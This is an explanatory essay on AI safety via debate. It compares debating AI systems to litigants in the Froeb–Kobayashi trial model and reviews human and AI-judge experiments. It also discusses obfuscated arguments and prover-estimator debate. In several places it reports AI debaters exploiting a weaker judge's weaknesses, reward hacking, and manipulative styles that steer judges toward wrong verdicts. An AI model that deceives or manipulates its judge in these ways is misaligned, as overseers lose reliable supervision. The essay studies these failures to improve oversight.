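Even with hard evidence and evenly matched parties, a neutral investigator may do better. In the comparison that favoured neither procedure overall, Kobayashi and Froeb assumed that the adversarial court uses the difference between the two sides' most favourable pieces of evidence, and that the inquisitorial court uses the average of a neutral sample.

A simple statistical parallel is a court valuing a damaged building from ten appraisals. Suppose the appraisals are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range $100,000 wide centred on the true value. The plaintiff reports the highest, the defendant reports the lowest, and the court takes the midpoint. The midpoint's typical error is about $6,200, compared with $9,100 for the average of all ten. If the appraisals instead follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the average's typical error is still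 $9,100, but the midpoint's rises to about $12,400, because the highest and lowest appraisals then vary much more from one sample to the next.

The midpoint's accuracy also depends on both sides putting in equal effort. If the plaintiff can afford 20 appraisers and the defendant only 5, all drawing from the original $100,000 range, the court's midpoint will on average be about $6,000 too high. The average of all 25 valuations would not have this bias.

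## What the result says about AI debate

Equal effort is hard to arrange in court, where one side can often afford more experts than the other. It is easier to arrange in AI debate, because copies of the same AI system can argue both sides. In this method, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a less capable judge, a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. AI debate is a form of scalable oversight, the set of methods that let people supervise AI systems on questions they cannot judge unaided.

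Suppose a company wants to know whether a 50,000-line program is safe to install. Nobody there has time to read it, but two AI systems can read all of it and point a human judge to particular lines. A developer can also train the systems by rewarding whichever one wins the judge's verdict. The hope is that honest answers win more often, so that training makes the systems more honest. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, trace this idea to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, and write that it should work as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

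### From jury to AI judge

*Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* compares AI debate with a trial, because courts are among the few places where people judge high-stakes arguments to find the truth. Froeb and Kobayashi were not writing about AI, but their formal model of a trial can be applied to debate in the same way. The litigants become the debaters, the jury becomes the judge, and the coin flips become facts that the judge can check, such as quotations from a document. The money at stake becomes the reward for winning, and the cost of a flip becomes the effort of finding a useful fact. Finally, p becomes the share of checkable facts that favour one answer.

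The experiment by Michael and colleagues closely fits Froeb and Kobayashi's model. Two debaters argued about a short story that the judge could not read, and each could quote brief excerpts from it. The software highlighted genuine quotations, which made them hard evidence. A debater could leave out awkward passages but could not invent helpful ones.

If the result carries over, the judge doesn't have to work out what each debater left out, because the opponent has a reason to supply it. A judge who initially favours the wrong answer can still reach the right one, as long as both debaters have enough at stake to produce evidence. Copies of one model should also have similar skill and need similar resources to produce evidence, which avoids the distortion a richer litigant causes. But they are not perfectly matched, because a debater defending the false answer has to argue against its own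 knowledge, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. This helps the judge only when the model's knowledge is correct.

The result also depends on each side deciding when to stop, but AI debates usually limit how much each side can say. Suppose p is 0.7, the stake is 1,000 times the cost of a flip, and each side may report at most 20 flips. Both sides will use their full allowance, so a jury with no prior will see 20 heads and 20 tails and estimate 0.50. It would see the same evidence if p were 0.3. A jury's initial bias would also affect its estimate. The jury that starts at 0.2 (a = 2, b = 8) ends at 0.44, and the one that starts at 0.8 ends at 0.56.

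A designer could let debaters decide when to stop by penalizing them for each quotation instead of setting a limit. Michael and colleagues penalized the judge, but not the debaters, for each extra round, because they did not want a debater who expected to lose to give up early. In the coin model, the jury learns the answer because the side with the weaker case gives up earlier. When both sides have equal space, the judge has to weigh how strongly each fact bears on the question, which Froeb and Kobayashi's jury never does.

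### When one fact outweighs the rest

Even a perfect estimate of p may not answer the question. A jury dividing fault between two parties needs a share, but a company deciding whether to install a program needs a yes or a no. Suppose 19 of 20 checkable facts about the program favour "safe", such as that it passes its tests and encrypts passwords, but the twentieth is a line of code that sends customers' files to a stranger. A judge who counts facts will correctly find that 95 per cent of them favour "safe", and will wrongly approve the program.

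A judge who understands the code will give such a line more weight than the other 19 facts together, because safe programs almost never contain one and its likelihood ratio is therefore very large. The debater arguing "unsafe" has a strong incentive to find the line and can show it quickly. This case is closer to Milgrom and Roberts' argument, in which the injured party holds the proof, than to the coin model. Debate looks better here than counting facts would suggest, but only if the judge can recognise a fatal flaw when shown one.

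Debaters may also try to prevent that recognition. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) presents a simple mathematical model of AI debate. One case it analyses resembles the coin model, with each argument serving as an independent piece of evidence. The paper argues that even very simple debates give debaters reasons to confuse the judge or to stall when they are losing. Litigants in the coin model can't do either, because they can only report coin flips.

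### Errors that neither side can find

In the coin model, the side with the weaker case can always find more evidence if it pays enough. But some arguments contain errors that nobody can find with a reasonable amount of effort. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function contains bugs without knowing where they are, and the programmer may not know either.

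An obfuscated argument exploits this problem. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many smaller claims. At least one of them must be wrong, but neither debater can tell which. The honest debater can say that there is an error somewhere but cannot show it to the judge, and finding it might take exponentially more computing power than the dishonest debater used. Matching the debaters' skill doesn't prevent this, because building such an argument is far easier than refuting it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things that debate needs to work.

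Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed new rules, which they call prover-estimator debate. One AI system is the prover and the other is the estimator, and each round has the same steps:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these claims and predicts whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
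4. The chosen claim becomes the current claim for the next round.

The judge checks only whether the new probabilities fit the one the estimator gave earlier for the larger claim. If they clash in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points and the estimator loses the same number. If the prediction was wrong, the points go the other way. By the last round, the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to decide directly whether it is true. The points more than double each round, so a success in a late round outweighs all the earlier rounds combined.

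Under these rules, the estimator doesn't have to find a hidden error. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that the estimator can efficiently produce probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the true ones. A lying prover's predictions are then no better than coin tosses, and its expected reward is close to zero. An honest prover can guarantee itself a higher reward.

The proof that honest provers can win assumes stability, meaning that the main claim must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps to hold breaks this assumption. If the estimator rates each step 99 per cent likely given the earlier ones, it can end up rating the whole proof 37 per cent likely, even though each estimate is off by at most one point. Stable arguments exist when a claim rests on enough independent pieces of evidence. The coin model also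 describes this situation, so the new rules work best where counting was already most reasonable.

Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work but said the protocol does not solve her original examples. Irving told another reader that the debaters must be similar models, because a much stronger prover could hide things from the estimator. A third reader asked what happens if human judges consistently rate cheerful claims as more probable, which would let the prover choose its wording to suit them. Irving agreed that systematic bias can defeat the method and called it a big issue. The new rules therefore address hidden errors but mostly don't correct the judge's own errors.

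### Whether debaters play well

Froeb and Kobayashi's result assumes that both sides make the best possible choices. In the earlier example with no prior, the plaintiff reports 147 heads and the defendant 63 tails, which gives the correct estimate of 0.70. If the defendant carelessly stops halfway and the plaintiff doesn't adjust, the estimate rises to 0.82, and a naive jury cannot detect the error.

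Real debaters make such mistakes. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46 per cent of the cases where the judge chose the wrong answer. Training should reduce these mistakes if it explores enough strategies to find the best ones. UK AISI lists a guarantee of such exploration as another requirement.

But dishonesty may be the best strategy against a fallible judge. Carro and colleagues describe a recent study in which Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues also cite a more encouraging study by Kenton and colleagues, in which debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted) than a standard method that uses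 AI feedback.

### Experiments with neutral judges

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team, to act as debaters and judges. The judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories, choosing between one right and one wrong answer. In debate, two people each defended a different answer. In consultancy, the usual comparison for AI debate, the judge heard one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debate and 74 per cent after consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

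The consultancy figure shows that these judges were not naive, because a judge who accepted everything the adviser said would have been right only half the time. The experiment therefore shows that an opponent helps even judges who already expect evidence to be presented selectively. This is encouraging, but it is different from what Froeb and Kobayashi proved.

The experiment by Michael and colleagues shows almost nothing about whether debate corrects bias, because the judges knew nothing about the stories and so had no prejudice to correct. When they gave their opinions before each debate, they put the probability of each answer between 45 and 55 per cent in 91 per cent of debates. The researchers also tried GPT-4, then a leading AI system, as the debater and found no difference between debate and consultancy.

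Later research suggests that much of debate's advantage comes from revealing evidence, as the coin model would predict. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage over consultancy weakens when the judge can also read the passage. According to Carro and colleagues, the same paper itself found that debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

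### Experiments with biased judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people who already have opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from AI systems. Carro and colleagues ran a similar test on ten less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. They grouped judges by whether each judge held the right general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft exist, and then asked about a more specific claim. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

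| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues: sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Carro and colleagues: right general belief | 61.7 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Carro and colleagues: wrong general belief | 20.0 | 44.4 | 37.5 | 34.4 |

Both studies bear on the claim that competition removes the effect of a biased prior. In the COVID-19 study, mainstream and sceptical judges each gained about 7 points from debate and finished almost level. But they had also started almost level, so their general opinions had caused little bias for debate to remove. Rahman and colleagues also found that debate changed the minds of 62 per cent of wrong judges who had low confidence, but only 33 per cent of those who had high confidence. A stubborn jury in the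 coin model is likewise harder to correct when the amount of evidence is fixed.

The study by Carro and colleagues is a better test, because the two groups started 42 points apart. Debate narrowed the gap to 26 points, so much of the bias remained. Judges with the wrong general belief were still wrong more often than right. Accuracy across all 92 judges in debate rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while the 80 judges in consultancy did not improve. But the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and the final difference between debate and consultancy, about 9 points, is small enough to be due to chance.

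Froeb and Kobayashi's litigants adapt their evidence to the jury's prior. The debaters in both studies could not do this, because the number of rounds was fixed and they did not know what the human judges believed. Rahman and colleagues tested whether such knowledge matters by using AI judges that imitated particular people. In three-round debates it made little difference: the judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters knew who was being imitated and 77.3 per cent when they did not.

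AI judges can also become less accurate after a debate. When Carro and colleagues instructed the model Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy on the specific claims fell from 13 per cent before the debate to 8 per cent afterwards. Those instructions may have led it to play a role instead of weighing the arguments, but even without them, the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Some stronger models improved.

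Juries have several members, and Carro and colleagues found some benefit in having several judges. They put human judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43 per cent before the debate to 63 per cent after it. In a separate condition, discussing the debate with each other added nothing to what people had gained from reading it.

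The result also assumes that the jury counts each piece of evidence correctly whatever it already believes, which is less well supported. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received AI-written advice on what to check. The advice did not improve accuracy, which was 73 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it. On average, people in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

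This main experiment did not include debate, so it shows what happens when nobody argues for the other side. In a preliminary test with 192 people, those who talked to an AI system and also read one-turn debates were right 73 per cent of the time, no better than the AI system alone at 75 per cent. Recchia and colleagues also question the usual comparison with a consultant who is wrong half the time, because such a consultant is easy to beat. They knew of no public test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a leading AI system that gave its own best answer.

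Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the same assumption within debates. They say courtroom argument inspired the study. Each of 369 people read a detective story debate between two AI systems, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both sides drew on the same story, but in most of the debates one side used a style meant to exploit a bias, such as padding its argument, using jargon or committing logical fallacies.

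Among the judges of these manipulated debates who explained their verdicts, 121 of 196 (62 per cent) sided with the manipulator. Among all 297 judges, about 59 per cent did. If the style had no effect, the figure would have been about 50 per cent, because the researchers applied it equally often to each side. If a side's chance of winning equals its share of the evidence, as in Gong and McAfee's version of the model, 59 per cent is roughly what we would expect if judges counted each of the manipulator's facts 1.4 times. Competition doesn't correct this kind of error, as the earlier example of a jury that counts heads twice showed.

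The effect may be smaller for a typical attempt at manipulation, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. But even though the debaters had equal access to the facts, the judges were right only about 52 per cent of the time overall, little better than guessing. The task was deliberately hard, as the innocent suspect in each story was the one earlier readers had most often blamed.

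Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The order of evidence makes no difference in the coin model. But the speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other 209. But they found the culprit about as often as the others did, 52 per cent of the time against 51 per cent.
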